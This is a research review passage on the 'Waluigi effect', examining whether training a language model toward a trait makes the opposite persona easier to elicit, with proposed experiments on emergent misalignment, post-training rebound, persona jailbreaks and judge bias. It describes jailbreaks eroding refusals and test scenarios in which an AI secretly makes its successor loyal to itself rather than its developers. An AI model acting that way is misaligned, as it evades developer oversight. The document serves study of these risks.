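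Even harmless training can produce some bad behaviour. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and a judge then rated 5.88% of its coherent replies to other questions as misaligned. The figure was 4.52% when the training data was scatological but harmless. So if a model trained to be polite were rude in 5% of its replies, the rudeness might have nothing to do with the training being about politeness.

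In Lee and colleagues' mathematical model of the Waluigi effect, Luigi's opponents gain weight. The model also predicts that bringing out the opposite persona and then suppressing it should reduce misalignment more than strengthening the good persona alone. If this prediction failed, it would count against the model. Success would be weaker evidence for the model, since training against a behaviour could make it rarer whether or not the behaviour belonged to an opposite persona.

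### Comparing whole characters

A jailbroken chatbot that is rude and racist may have become the opposite of the trained assistant, or only an ordinary villain. Nardo's sketch of ChatGPT as a list of traits suggests a way to tell which. A researcher can score the jailbroken model on the same traits and calculate the cosine between the two lists. This is the sum of the products of the matching scores, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared scores. A cosine of +1 means the character is the same, with every trait keeping its sign and relative strength, and −1 means it is completely inverted.

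| Character | Polite | Liberal | Racist | Smart | Deceitful | Cosine with the sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nardo's sketch of ChatGPT | +0.8 | +0.4 | −0.7 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +1.00 |
| Has lost its restraint on racism | +0.8 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.81 |
| Openly racist, otherwise unchanged | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.31 |
| Rude, otherwise unchanged | −0.8 | +0.4 | −0.7 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.10 |
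| Stock villain | −0.8 | 0 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.8 | −0.74 |
| Full inversion | −0.8 | −0.4 | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −1.00 |

A model that is still polite and has only lost its restraint on racism is easy to tell from an inverted one. A stock villain is harder to tell apart because it scores −0.74, which is too close to −1 when measurements are noisy. It scores this low even though it is as smart as the original and has no politics, because most of the traits in the sketch are morally loaded and any villain will reverse the largest of them.

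Measuring morally neutral traits as well solves much of this problem. Suppose training had also made the assistant formal (+0.6) and wordy (+0.7). A full inversion would be casual and terse and would still score −1, while a villain who stayed formal and wordy would score only −0.14. The neutral traits must be ones that the developers trained into the model, because the hypothesis gives no reason to expect other traits to reverse.

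Researchers have to compare the cosine with a prediction made in advance. If P is politeness alone, a perfect inversion is a model that is rude but otherwise unchanged, and its cosine is +0.10. The right test is then whether politeness changes sign while the other traits stay the same. Researchers should predict a cosine near −1 only if P is the assistant's whole character.

The cosine doesn't measure the strength of the traits, which also matters. A model with every trait reversed but at a tenth of the original strength also scores −1, although it is close to having no character. It helps to measure each trait as a difference from the base model's average under the same prompts. A model that has returned to base-model behaviour then scores about 0 on each trait, and an inverted model is on the opposite side of zero from the trained assistant.

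There is good evidence that a single score hides such differences. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They also gave each fine-tuned model the short set of questions researchers usually use, which yields one misalignment rate. Among pairs with identical rates, the median gap on the behaviour where the two models differed most was 0.28, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. Repeated measurements of the same model differed by only 0.07. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the short test despite a clear rise in discrimination.

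Much of their method could be reused to test for inversion. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers, and they tracked capability, coherence and refusals alongside the bad behaviour. But all eight behaviours are bad, so the profiles can't distinguish an opposite persona from a general misalignment direction. They also measured changes from the finished assistant, so detecting a return to base-model behaviour would require the base model's profile as well.

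The scale divides each increase by the largest increase possible, so a trait that starts at a higher rate scores higher for the same percentage-point rise. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as 0.11, while a rise from 70% to 80% counts as 0.33. Before fine-tuning, the models already gave deceptive answers on 46% to 70% of the relevant items, so the large shifts in deception look larger on this scale than in percentage points. A test of inversion should report both measures.

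Fine-tuning can also distort a profile by making answers more extreme across the board. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o answered rating questions in the role of assigned personas, 19% of its answers were at either end of the scale. Fine-tuning on insecure code raised this to 73%, and fine-tuning on secure code raised it to 48%, so more than half of the increase occurred without any insecure examples. A mild dislike can therefore be scored as hatred just because the model uses the middle of the scale less.

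### Noise in the questionnaires

The easiest way to get a trait profile is to give the model a personality test, but its answers are unstable. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected more than two million responses from 25 open models. They used two standard questionnaires, one on the Big Five personality traits and one on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness, along with versions they adapted for language models. In most of their experiments, the models always chose the most probable token, which removes the usual randomness.

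Changing the order of the questions still changed the answers. Across 250 orders, even models with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Smaller models' answers generally varied more. Letting models reason before answering usually increased the variation, and answers to the adapted questionnaires were no more stable than answers to the originals. Keeping earlier questions in the context made models below 50 billion parameters less consistent and larger ones more consistent.

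This makes a single run nearly useless for detecting a small shift, but if the 250 orders behave like independent samples, averaging over them reduces a standard deviation of 0.3 to a standard error of about 0.02. A persona that changes the amount of variation is harder to handle, and Tosato and colleagues found that prompts for misaligned personas tended to increase it.

Suppose a model's average rudeness is 2 out of 5 and any answer above 3 counts as −P. If the answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 0.04% score above 3. With a standard deviation of 0.6, nearly 5% do, although the average is the same. The researcher should therefore check whether unusually polite answers have become more common too. If they have, the model has become less consistent and there may be no inversion to explain.

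Tosato and colleagues also acknowledge that these questionnaires lack formal validation for language models, and that a model's self-reports may not match its behaviour. A test of politeness should include conversations in which the model could be rude, not only questions about whether it is.

### Judges and blind scoring

When there are thousands of replies to score, another language model usually does the scoring. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same replies with different judges and slightly different cut-off rules, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Researchers who used one judge before training and another afterwards could therefore measure a threefold change even if the model hadn't changed.

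The instructions to the judge are often far from neutral. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) includes a prompt in which the researcher tells the judge that the model might be harmful to humans and that the priority is to avoid missing any harmful cases. This is sensible for a safety check, where a missed case is worse than a false alarm, but it is a poor way to estimate how often −P occurs because it encourages the judge to count doubtful cases.

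The direction of a change can be much more reliable than its size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied five cut-offs for misalignment, between 20 and 40, to about 509,000 replies that a judge had already scored from 0 to 100. The direction of the effect stayed the same in more than 96% of comparisons. But the judge and the scores also stayed the same, and most of the models had changed in the same direction. A small inversion effect might not hold with a different judge.

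Blind scoring removes some of the bias. The scorers, whether people or models, should see the replies in random order and without labels, so they don't know which model wrote a reply or what the researcher hopes to find. They should also rate P and −P separately, as *PERSONA* does for ten opposing trait poles. On a single scale from polite to rude, a neutral reply and one that alternates between flattery and insults can both score in the middle. Separate ratings distinguish them, because the neutral reply scores low on both.

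Domingues and colleagues measured the change in behaviour separately with two judges from different companies, then averaged the two changes. That is better than averaging the scores, since one judge may be harsher throughout. People should still check a sample of replies from before and after training, because a judge's error rate may change when the model's style does. Agreement with human labels isn't enough to show that the judgements are correct. Gupta and colleagues examined a deception benchmark with a reported human agreement of 97.1% and found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to decide whether the model had deceived anyone.

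### Registering the test in advance

A researcher with so many choices could find an inversion by trying combinations until one produced it. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested models for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates toward it, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a paper that reported a few well-chosen combinations could have supported almost any conclusion.

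Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data. Vaccaro's template covers the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the judge's version and instructions, and the rules for excluding replies. A preregistration for an inversion test would add the chosen traits and their opposites, the ladder of prompts, the control traits, and the smallest effect that counts. It should also state what result would refute the claim, for example that the difficulty of eliciting −P fell no further than the average difficulty of eliciting the control traits.

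Researchers need a separate rule for counting refusals, since post-training often makes them more common. For example, a model might give 10 rude replies in 100 both before and after training, but also refuse 40 of the requests after training. Excluding refusals would raise the rate of rudeness from 10% to 17%, even though the number of rude replies didn't change. Counting refusals as polite replies would keep the rate at 10%. Either rule is defensible if the researcher chooses it before seeing which one produces an effect.

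Vaccaro discusses the objection that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, and answers that the low cost makes it easy to search for a pleasing result. Another objection is that researchers can search first and register only the version that worked. The template therefore asks them to disclose their pilot tests, although they could still be dishonest. For inversion, a researcher could develop the prompts on one set of traits and run the registered test on another. Running it on the first suitable open model released after registration would be stricter still, because nobody could have used that model to tune the prompts.

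A small preregistered test of ideas from Nardo's post dates from April 2023. The LessWrong post *Pre-registering a study* predicted that a model would give more false answers if its context already contained some, and that the effect would grow if the prompt flattered the model's intelligence, because Nardo had argued that exaggerated praise makes a text read like fiction. *Research report incorrectness cascades corrected* gives the results for GPT-3.5, which answered two-option factual questions under ten different prompts after seeing zero to ten false answers presented as its own.

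The first prediction held. For seven of the prompts, the rate of false answers rose gradually to about 70% after ten earlier false answers, well above the 50% expected from guessing. When the model was told to be consistent, or to choose between a Luigi who is always right and a Waluigi who is always wrong, the rate passed 90% after four false answers. The second prediction failed, because claiming an IQ of 1,000 had no significantly different effect from claiming an IQ of 100.

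The experiment involved no training, so it didn't test claim (a), but it shows how registration can help. Without the registered plan, the author could have left out the failed prediction or presented the strong result from the Waluigi prompt as the main finding. But the plan didn't protect against programming errors. A bug affected an earlier version of the results, and fixing it changed the data greatly.

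## Does training a trait make its opposite easier to bring out?

The direct way to test claim (a) is to train copies of one base model on increasing amounts of P and measure how hard −P is to elicit from each copy. Nobody appears to have published this experiment, but several groups have published similar ones. Their results are easier to judge when compared with a design for the direct test.

### A proposed experiment

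In the proposed design below, P is hating croissants and −P is loving them. A real study would also use several other foods, since new models may have been trained on Nardo's post.

1. Choose an open base model and fine-tune it lightly on ordinary questions and answers that express no opinions about food, so that it responds to questions at all. This model has a P dose of zero.
2. Write 16,000 short conversations in which the assistant expresses a dislike of croissants. Vary the wording and the setting, and leave out any rule against liking croissants.
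3. Train separate copies of the model on 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 of these conversations. Top up the smaller sets with factual text about croissants, so that every copy trains on 16,000 examples in total.
4. Train control copies in the same way on −P, on an unrelated dislike such as hating jazz, and on the factual text alone.
5. Ask every copy what it thinks of croissants, to check that the training worked.
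6. Give every copy the same ladder of prompts for −P, and record how often it praises croissants at each rung. The elicitation cost is again the first rung to reach 50%.

The copies trained on factual text test whether reading a lot about croissants makes any opinion about them easier to bring out. The copies trained to hate jazz test whether learning a strong opinion makes a model more opinionated in general, and therefore readier to praise croissants on request. The copies trained on −P check the ladder, since a model trained to love croissants should reach 50% at an early rung. They also allow the reverse test, because the hypothesis should apply equally to a model trained to love croissants and then asked to hate them.

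Claim (a) predicts that training on P makes −P easier to elicit than it was before training and easier than it is in the controls. Nardo didn't say how the effect should depend on the amount of training. A small dose might teach the model that croissants are something people have opinions about, making both liking and disliking them easier to elicit. A large dose might make the dislike so firm that −P becomes harder to elicit than it was before training. An experiment with a single dose could find either effect, so researchers should test several doses and register in advance how they expect the effect to change with dose.

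A second version of the training data could add an explicit rule, such as an instruction never to praise croissants. Nardo's argument that rules appear where people break them applies only to this version. If −P became easier to elicit with the rule and harder without it, the result would support that argument and weaken the one about description length.

### How many models to train

Suppose that at one rung of the ladder the zero-dose model praises croissants in 10% of its replies, and the researcher wants to be able to detect a rise to 15%. The usual formula for the number of replies needed from each arm is

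n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. A slightly more careful version of the formula gives about 690 replies per arm. Detecting a smaller rise, from 10% to 12%, takes about 3,800.

Claim (a) is about what the training does in general, so testing it takes more than one trained model in each arm. If a researcher fine-tunes the same base model twice on the same conversations in a different order, the two results will differ a little. Collecting 690 replies from one trained model in each arm is easy, but it gives a precise figure only for those particular models.

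Suppose that models trained by the same recipe differ in their true rate of praise with a standard deviation of four percentage points (an invented figure). With one model per arm and no real effect, the two arms will differ by five points or more about 40% of the time. A test that treats the 690 replies as independent will find a significant difference nearly 60% of the time. Collecting 10,000 replies from each model raises that to almost 90%, because the test becomes sensitive enough to detect the accidental difference between the two models.

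The analysis should therefore treat each training run as one data point and compare the runs' average rates. Under the same assumption, detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 12 runs per arm with 690 replies from each, or about 18 runs per arm with 100 replies from each. The second option uses less than a quarter as many replies. Each run needs its own random order and its own sample of conversations. A small pilot can replace the invented four points with a measured figure.

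The full design has 13 arms, one for each of four doses of three traits and one for the factual text. At 12 runs per arm, it requires 156 runs. A first study could test only the smallest and largest doses, which would take 84 runs.

### More positive training, faster reversal

The closest published experiments measure how much further training it takes to bring out −P, whereas the design above uses prompts. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two base models, Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B, first toward a trait and then against it. In one task, the trait was writing positive film reviews. The model continued an IMDb review from its first two to eight tokens, and a classifier judged whether the continuation was positive. In the other task, the trait was replying safely to questions from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions with safe and unsafe answers, and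 another model scored how safe the replies were.

Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, then trained each one on between 100 and 2,000 negative examples. The models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse than those of the models with less positive training. The fall was steep at first and soon levelled off. Ji and colleagues call the rapid decline "rebound" and attribute it to a tendency to return to what the model learned in pre-training.

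The models with the most training toward P ended up furthest toward −P, which looks a lot like claim (a). But how fast a trait falls and where it stops falling are separate matters. The table shows three patterns that such an experiment could produce, using invented percentages for the share of replies that praise croissants.

| | No P training | 1,000 examples of P | 10,000 examples of P |
|---|---|---|---|
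| Before any training on −P | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| After 200 examples of −P, if P persists | 60% | 45% | 20% |
| After 200 examples of −P, if the models converge | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After 200 examples of −P, if the trained models overshoot | 60% | 70% | 80% |

If the models converge, the one with the most P training has moved 59 points and the untrained one 30. The trained model has lost its trait fastest, yet −P is no easier to elicit from it than from a model that never had the trait. Only the overshoot would favour inversion, and that requires the trained model to end up further toward −P than an untrained model given the same 200 examples of praise. Passing the base model's original 30% isn't enough, because those examples took even the untrained model past it.

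The results of Ji and colleagues resemble the last two columns of the overshoot row. They have no result for the first column because their smallest positive dose was 1,000 examples. They also published the scores only as curves, without a table, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

Even if the missing column turned out to fit, the film review result could have a more ordinary explanation. A model trained on 10,000 positive reviews has learned that people mention the acting, complain about the length and compare the film with the book. When it is then trained on negative reviews, it only has to learn to change the verdict. This is close to Nardo's argument that the trait is complicated but its sign is simple. It would make −P easier to bring out without any hidden hostile persona in the model. Training on neutral film reviews might help just as much, which is why the proposed design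 includes factual text about croissants.

Ji and colleagues also reversed the order, training on negative film reviews first and positive ones afterwards, and the models rebounded again. They also found rebound in a model with 72 billion parameters and in tests where the second stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost the trait faster at first and more slowly later. So did versions of the small model TinyLlama that had seen more pre-training text. These comparisons make it unwise to test for inversion at only one size. They are less certain than they look, though, because the shaded bands around the curves show the spread across positive doses, not across repeated training runs.

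In a separate test, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the replies of later ones and later versions on the replies of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier replies gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, meaning that the model predicted its training text better, by margins of 0.0002 to about 0.096. This supports the idea that a fine-tuned model returns easily to its earlier state, but an earlier version of a model is not its opposite, so the result doesn't show that training a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out.

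### Why a model might spring back

Ji and colleagues explain the rebound with a theorem about compression. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it well, so they use compression to measure how well the model fits each set of training data. If the pre-training data is 1,000 times larger than the data that taught the model to be safe, then under the theorem, a little extra training on something else damages the fit to the safety data on the order of 1,000 times more than the fit to the pre-training data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more under the same pull.

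The theorem assumes that the model learns from all the data together and that the datasets share a particular heavy-tailed distribution. It covers only which data the model continues to fit, not opposite traits. It is also hard to reconcile with the main result. More positive examples should make the weaker spring stiffer, so that it stretches less, but the models with more positive examples lost their trait faster.

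Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory that deals with this better. They let S be the probability that a model gives a reply with the desired trait, and calculate how S changes during a small step of training. In the simplest case, where each reply is a single token and training on one token has no side effects on the others, the change is proportional to

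S(1 − S) × (drive + rebound)

The drive depends on the new training data. It is positive if that data looks more like the model's replies with the trait than like its replies without it. The rebound depends only on the model's present state:

rebound = −S × A + (1 − S) × B

A measures how repetitive the replies with the trait are, and B does the same for the other replies. Each is the sum of the squared probabilities of the replies within its group. If the trait is refusal and the model has only one way to refuse, A is 1. If it has ten equally likely ways, A is 0.1.

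Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time and has ten equally likely harmful replies, so B is 0.1. If it always refuses in the same words, the rebound is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If it has ten equally likely refusals, the rebound is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08, about one-eleventh as strong. So the theory predicts that a model loses a trait more quickly if it was trained on repetitive examples.

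To test the prediction, Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to respond safely to harmful requests, using four sets of replies. One set repeated a single refusal sentence, another drew on ten sentences, a third contained safe answers written by a stronger model, and the last contained those answers rewritten in ten styles, such as poetic or witty. The more varied sets made the models safer initially. When the researchers then trained the models on unsafe replies, the models that had learned from more repetitive sets lost their safety faster, even when compared from the same starting level of safety.

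The formula also suggests that an overshoot could occur without any opposite persona. If the new data favours neither side, the drive is zero and S moves until the two parts of the rebound cancel. If A stays at 1 and B at 0.1, this happens at S = 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. If the base model showed the trait 30% of the time, a model that learned to hate croissants by repeating one sentence could therefore end up below its starting rate just because the sentence was always the same. Real models are much more complicated, but this is a good reason to vary the wording of the training conversations and to run one arm with repetitive wording for comparison.

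### Rebound from both directions

Huang and colleagues also repeated the two-stage experiment with newer models, adding Qwen3-8B to the two above for some of the tests. They used base models to avoid the effects of earlier safety training, and first trained each one on ordinary instructions. Each main stage used 8,192 training examples, and they ran every experiment three times, with different samples in a different order each time.

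After training on safe answers, the models returned to their baseline rate of safety soon after training on unsafe ones began, and the length of the safe training made little difference. Bad behaviour was just as fragile. Huang and colleagues trained models on harmful or incorrect advice until the models misbehaved in many situations, and a few steps of training on good advice then removed most of the misbehaviour.

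This symmetry is a problem for the version of the hypothesis in which a polite assistant conceals a rebellious persona that stays once it has emerged. If that were right, a model that had become openly villainous should be difficult to reform, and these models weren't. The symmetry is less of a problem for claim (a) by itself, which could apply to any trait, good or bad. But the safe models only returned to the baseline, so they lost P without acquiring a new tendency toward harm.

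Another result from Huang and colleagues is stronger evidence for the same point. They replaced the unsafe replies in the second stage with Alpaca, the ordinary instructions and answers used in the warm-up, and the models still lost much of their safety, even though that data contains nothing that promotes −P. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found something similar in models that companies had already trained to be safe. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on 3,000 harmless examples, choosing those that would change the model the most, and the success rate of attacks rose from 2.1% to 18.4%. When they chose examples that would change the model a moderate amount, the rate rose to only 5.8%.

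Bach and colleagues then measured how far the models' predictions were from those of the base model and the original safe model. After training on the most disruptive examples, Llama-3.1-8B was 0.51 from the base model and 0.14 from the safe model, compared with 0.68 and 0.06 after training on the middling ones. The disruptive examples had therefore moved it toward the base model, though it was still much closer to the safe one. Many of these examples asked for very short answers where the safe model would have given long ones. Training a chatbot to answer in one word can thus weaken its refusals without bringing out any character.

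These distances describe a model's predictions as a whole, so an increase in one particular opposite trait could still be hidden in them.

### What the earlier training leaves behind

A model that has returned to its baseline behaviour still retains some effects of its training. Huang and colleagues retrained models on the original trait after their scores had returned to within half a percentage point of the baseline for safety and film reviews, and within three points for misalignment. The longer the first round of training had been, the faster the models relearned the trait.

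They also measured how well Gemma-2-2B could still predict the text from the first round. Averaged over the three runs, the probability it gave to each token of the safe answers was about 26% higher than the base model's after a first round of 128 steps, and about 40% higher after one of 1,024. For the harmful advice, the figures were about 18% and 20%, and the results for lengths in between were noisy. In every case, the model's predictions still differed from the base model's, even though it had behaved like the base model in the test.

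In this case, the model keeps a readiness for P. If training toward P mainly left behind a readiness for −P, a model that had returned to its baseline should learn −P unusually easily. Huang and colleagues didn't test this, but a researcher could do so with the same measurement, by comparing how well the croissant-hating model and the base model predict new texts praising croissants. The copies trained on factual text would be essential, because any training on croissants should help a model predict words common in writing about them, such as "buttery".

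Huang and colleagues warn that, because of these traces, a model which has been through emergent misalignment may relapse after only a few steps of bad training, even though it passes every behavioural test. Such a model would be returning to behaviour it had already learned, whereas inversion would require the same readiness in a model that had only ever been trained toward good behaviour.

### Text that training only ever penalised

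Training toward P could strengthen −P through bad examples, since preference training often shows a model both a good reply and a bad one. A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* argued that a friendly model has to understand which behaviour is unfriendly in order to avoid it. Conmy replied that fine-tuning might only redirect the base model without improving its understanding, and he doubted that the inclination toward −P could grow if training never rewards it. He made an exception for training that deliberately provokes bad behaviour, as safety testers do.

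Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, studied a narrow form of this question with made-up passwords. Each password had 16 tokens drawn from an alphabet of 26, so a model that had learned nothing about the password would give each correct token a probability of 1 in 26, or 3.8%. The model, Pythia-160M, is tiny by current standards. Training had three phases.

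In the first phase, the model learned to produce random passwords after the word "regular". In the second, DPO taught it to avoid 2,560 particular passwords after the same word. The model had to memorise a password to avoid it reliably. In the third phase, the model learned to produce 95% of those forbidden passwords after the word "reverse", while still being trained to avoid them after "regular". It was only ever trained to avoid the other 5%.

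Roger then measured the probability of those remaining passwords after "reverse". During the third phase, it peaked at about 4.3% per token, 13% higher than the 3.8% expected by chance. Over a whole password, this makes the right answer about seven times likelier than chance, although chance is less than one in 10²². The effect appeared in all eight runs. Choosing the highest point favours a positive result, but random passwords measured the same way stayed slightly below chance.

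Conmy's doubt doesn't hold in every case, since a model can learn to produce text from examples that only penalised that text. But the result depended on the two prefix words and on freezing half of the network during the second phase, and it appeared only in some models and only when fewer than a quarter of the forbidden passwords were held back. The third phase also trained the model directly, on thousands of examples, to do the reverse of what it had learned. Chatbot developers don't normally do anything like this, although a user who writes "be the opposite of your usual self" is relying on the model to have learned something similar from ordinary text.

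Roger thinks jailbreaks are probably something else, because they often bring out text the base model could already produce, whereas the passwords were new to the model. By the same reasoning, if penalised examples can strengthen −P, the effect should be largest for traits whose opposites were rare in the base model's training data, so those traits would be worth testing.

The main version of the proposed experiment should therefore train only on examples of P, so that any gain in −P can't come from examples of −P. A second version could use DPO, with croissant-hating replies as the preferred ones and croissant-loving replies as the rejected ones. If −P became easier to elicit only in the second version, the rejected replies would be the likely cause. Developers could then reduce the effect by changing those replies, a much better outcome for them than if every trait came with an opposite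 persona.

### Training on well-behaved AIs

Another commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* predicted in 2023 that the effect would either turn out not to be real or mostly go away as models trained on more conversations with helpful AI assistants. The internet contained few such conversations at the time, so a model continuing one had to extrapolate from human characters in fiction, who often turn out to be traitors. If the training text contained many assistants that never turned bad, and that corrected themselves after small lapses, the model would learn that assistants are a separate category to which the usual plot twists don't apply.

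Two projects published in 2026 bear on this prediction, though neither tests it exactly. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to give a model its assistant character from the start of pre-training. The researchers wrote down the values they wanted, generated first-person moral reflections based on them, and added these reflections to 10% of the pre-training documents. In a test with models of 1.7 billion parameters, the paper reports that attacks from five collections of adversarial prompts succeeded 1.7% of the time on average. That was 63% lower than for a model trained without the reflections but given the same fine-tuning afterwards, which implies a rate of about 4.6% for that model.

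Unlike most of the experiments above, this one measured how easily prompts could bring out forbidden behaviour. More training toward P made that harder, which counts against claim (a), at least for this trait and this amount of training. The evidence would be stronger if the prompts had asked specifically for the opposite character. Most attacks are designed to get a harmful answer, and a model can resist them by recognising harmful requests, whatever characters it can play.

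Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to varying the dose of a trait and its opposite. They pre-trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on ordinary text, another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, and two more on ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents about AIs in difficult situations. The AIs in these documents behaved well for one model and badly for the other. The researchers then asked each model, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, the assistant was designing its successor and could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's.

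| Base model's training text | Bad choices, scenarios that the documents covered | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, including in scenarios they didn't cover. Each document also explained why the AI had rejected the other option, so the training text contained a great deal about bad behaviour. If describing a virtue reliably brought out the opposite vice, the effect would probably have appeared here. But after identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on these documents still made the bad choice only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

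But these are default choices. A model that behaves well 91% of the time might still need less prompting to become a villain than one that behaves well 66% of the time.

One result does look like an overshoot, but from bad behaviour to good. A model trained on extra text about badly behaved AIs made more bad choices than the ordinary model before post-training, and fewer afterwards. The extra training on bad behaviour seems to have made the later training toward good behaviour more effective. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model represents a bad behaviour more distinctly after seeing many examples of it, so post-training can target it more easily. This resembles Nardo's argument about description length, except that here the effect improved the model's behaviour.

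There are good reasons to be careful with this finding. Tice and colleagues trained one model of each kind, which took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Their error bars show how much the answers varied across eight ways of formatting the questions, but not how much two models would differ if trained on the same text in a different order. They also had no control with neutral documents about the same scenarios, so familiarity with the subject might explain the result as well as it could explain the film reviews. When they used other methods to add documents about bad AIs, some of the models stayed worse after post-training.

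Tice and colleagues have released their models, so researchers can partly test claim (a) without pre-training new ones. They could give the four post-trained models the same series of prompts, each asking more insistently for a selfish or deceitful AI. If the model pre-trained on text about well-behaved AIs became selfish or deceitful at an earlier prompt than the model pre-trained on ordinary text, despite behaving better by default, that would be direct evidence for inversion, though from a single pair of models. Because the trait is moral, a positive result would still need to be repeated with a non-moral trait, such as a liking for croissants.

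## Telling a persona flip from an ordinary jailbreak

Asking those four models for a selfish or deceitful AI would show how readily each one complies, but a model can comply without having an opposite persona. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to be helpful and harmless, and a jailbreak then gets it to explain how to break into a car. The same explanation, word for word, could come from a chatbot playing a character who wants to see cars stolen (−P) or from one that has simply stopped refusing and is answering as it would any other question (not-P).

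Harmless requests distinguish a persona flip from an ordinary jailbreak. If a user wants help with a wedding speech, a chatbot that has only stopped refusing will write a decent one, whereas one that has become the opposite of a helpful assistant would try to sabotage it. Researchers should therefore score replies to harmless requests as well as forbidden ones. A flip is easier to detect for a trait such as hating croissants, because the same question gets different answers from a model that loves them and a model with no view.

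Persona prompts are also hard to interpret because playing almost any character seems to make a chatbot more likely to give harmful answers. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, gave three open models harmful questions along with instructions to play someone likely to answer them. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the instructions. In another test, the models first answered a harmless question in one of 275 roles and then received a harmful one. The less assistant-like a model's internal activations were during the first reply, the more often its second reply was harmful (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). An angel and a demon were about equally far from the usual assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A researcher who tested only the demon would wrongly attribute to its character harm that comes from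 leaving the assistant role.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found something similar with a milder task, in which the open model gpt-oss-120B was asked to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups. In one version, it refused 23.8% of the time with no persona, 2.5% after a sentence describing it as agreeable, and 1.9% after a sentence describing it as disagreeable. The two opposite personas thus reduced refusals by nearly the same amount. Bose notes that testing a bare name with no traits would show whether any identity is enough to reduce refusals, but did not run that test.

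### A prompting experiment

An experiment on claim (a) can include these controls from the start. Let P again be hating croissants. The researcher needs the base model and three fine-tuned copies of it, one trained to hate croissants, one trained to love them, and one trained only on ordinary questions and answers. Each model gets four kinds of prompt:

- a description of a character who loves croissants;
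- an equally long description of a character who loves jazz;
- a name with no description;
- an equally long text with no character in it.

The model then answers questions about croissants. All four models should get the prompts in a format that a base model can simply continue.

The table shows invented percentages of replies that praise croissants. The "Untrained" column is for the copy trained only on ordinary questions and answers, and the other columns show possible results for the copy trained to hate croissants.

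| Prompt | Untrained | −P has become easier to elicit | Any persona undoes the training | −P has become harder to elicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croissant lover | 50% | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| Jazz lover | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Bare name | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| No character | 20% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The most important result is the interaction, which is whether training on P raises the response to the croissant-lover prompt more than the response to the other prompts. Log odds suit this comparison better than percentages, because a rate of 5% has little room to fall. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of praise to the chance of no praise, so a rate of 50% has log odds of 0, 20% has −1.39 and 5% has −2.94.

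In the untrained model, the croissant lover scores 1.39 higher than the jazz lover. If −P has become easier to elicit, the gap in the trained model is 3.79, so the interaction is +2.41. If any persona undoes the training, the gap is still 1.39 and the interaction is zero. But in that case, a researcher who compared the croissant lover only with the text with no character would find an interaction of +1.56 and might report an inversion.

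In the last column, the interaction is +1.15 because the opposite persona overcomes the training better than the other prompts do. But the trained model still praises croissants less often than the untrained one under the same prompt, so −P has become harder to elicit. Claim (a) therefore requires both a positive interaction and a higher rate than in the untrained model.

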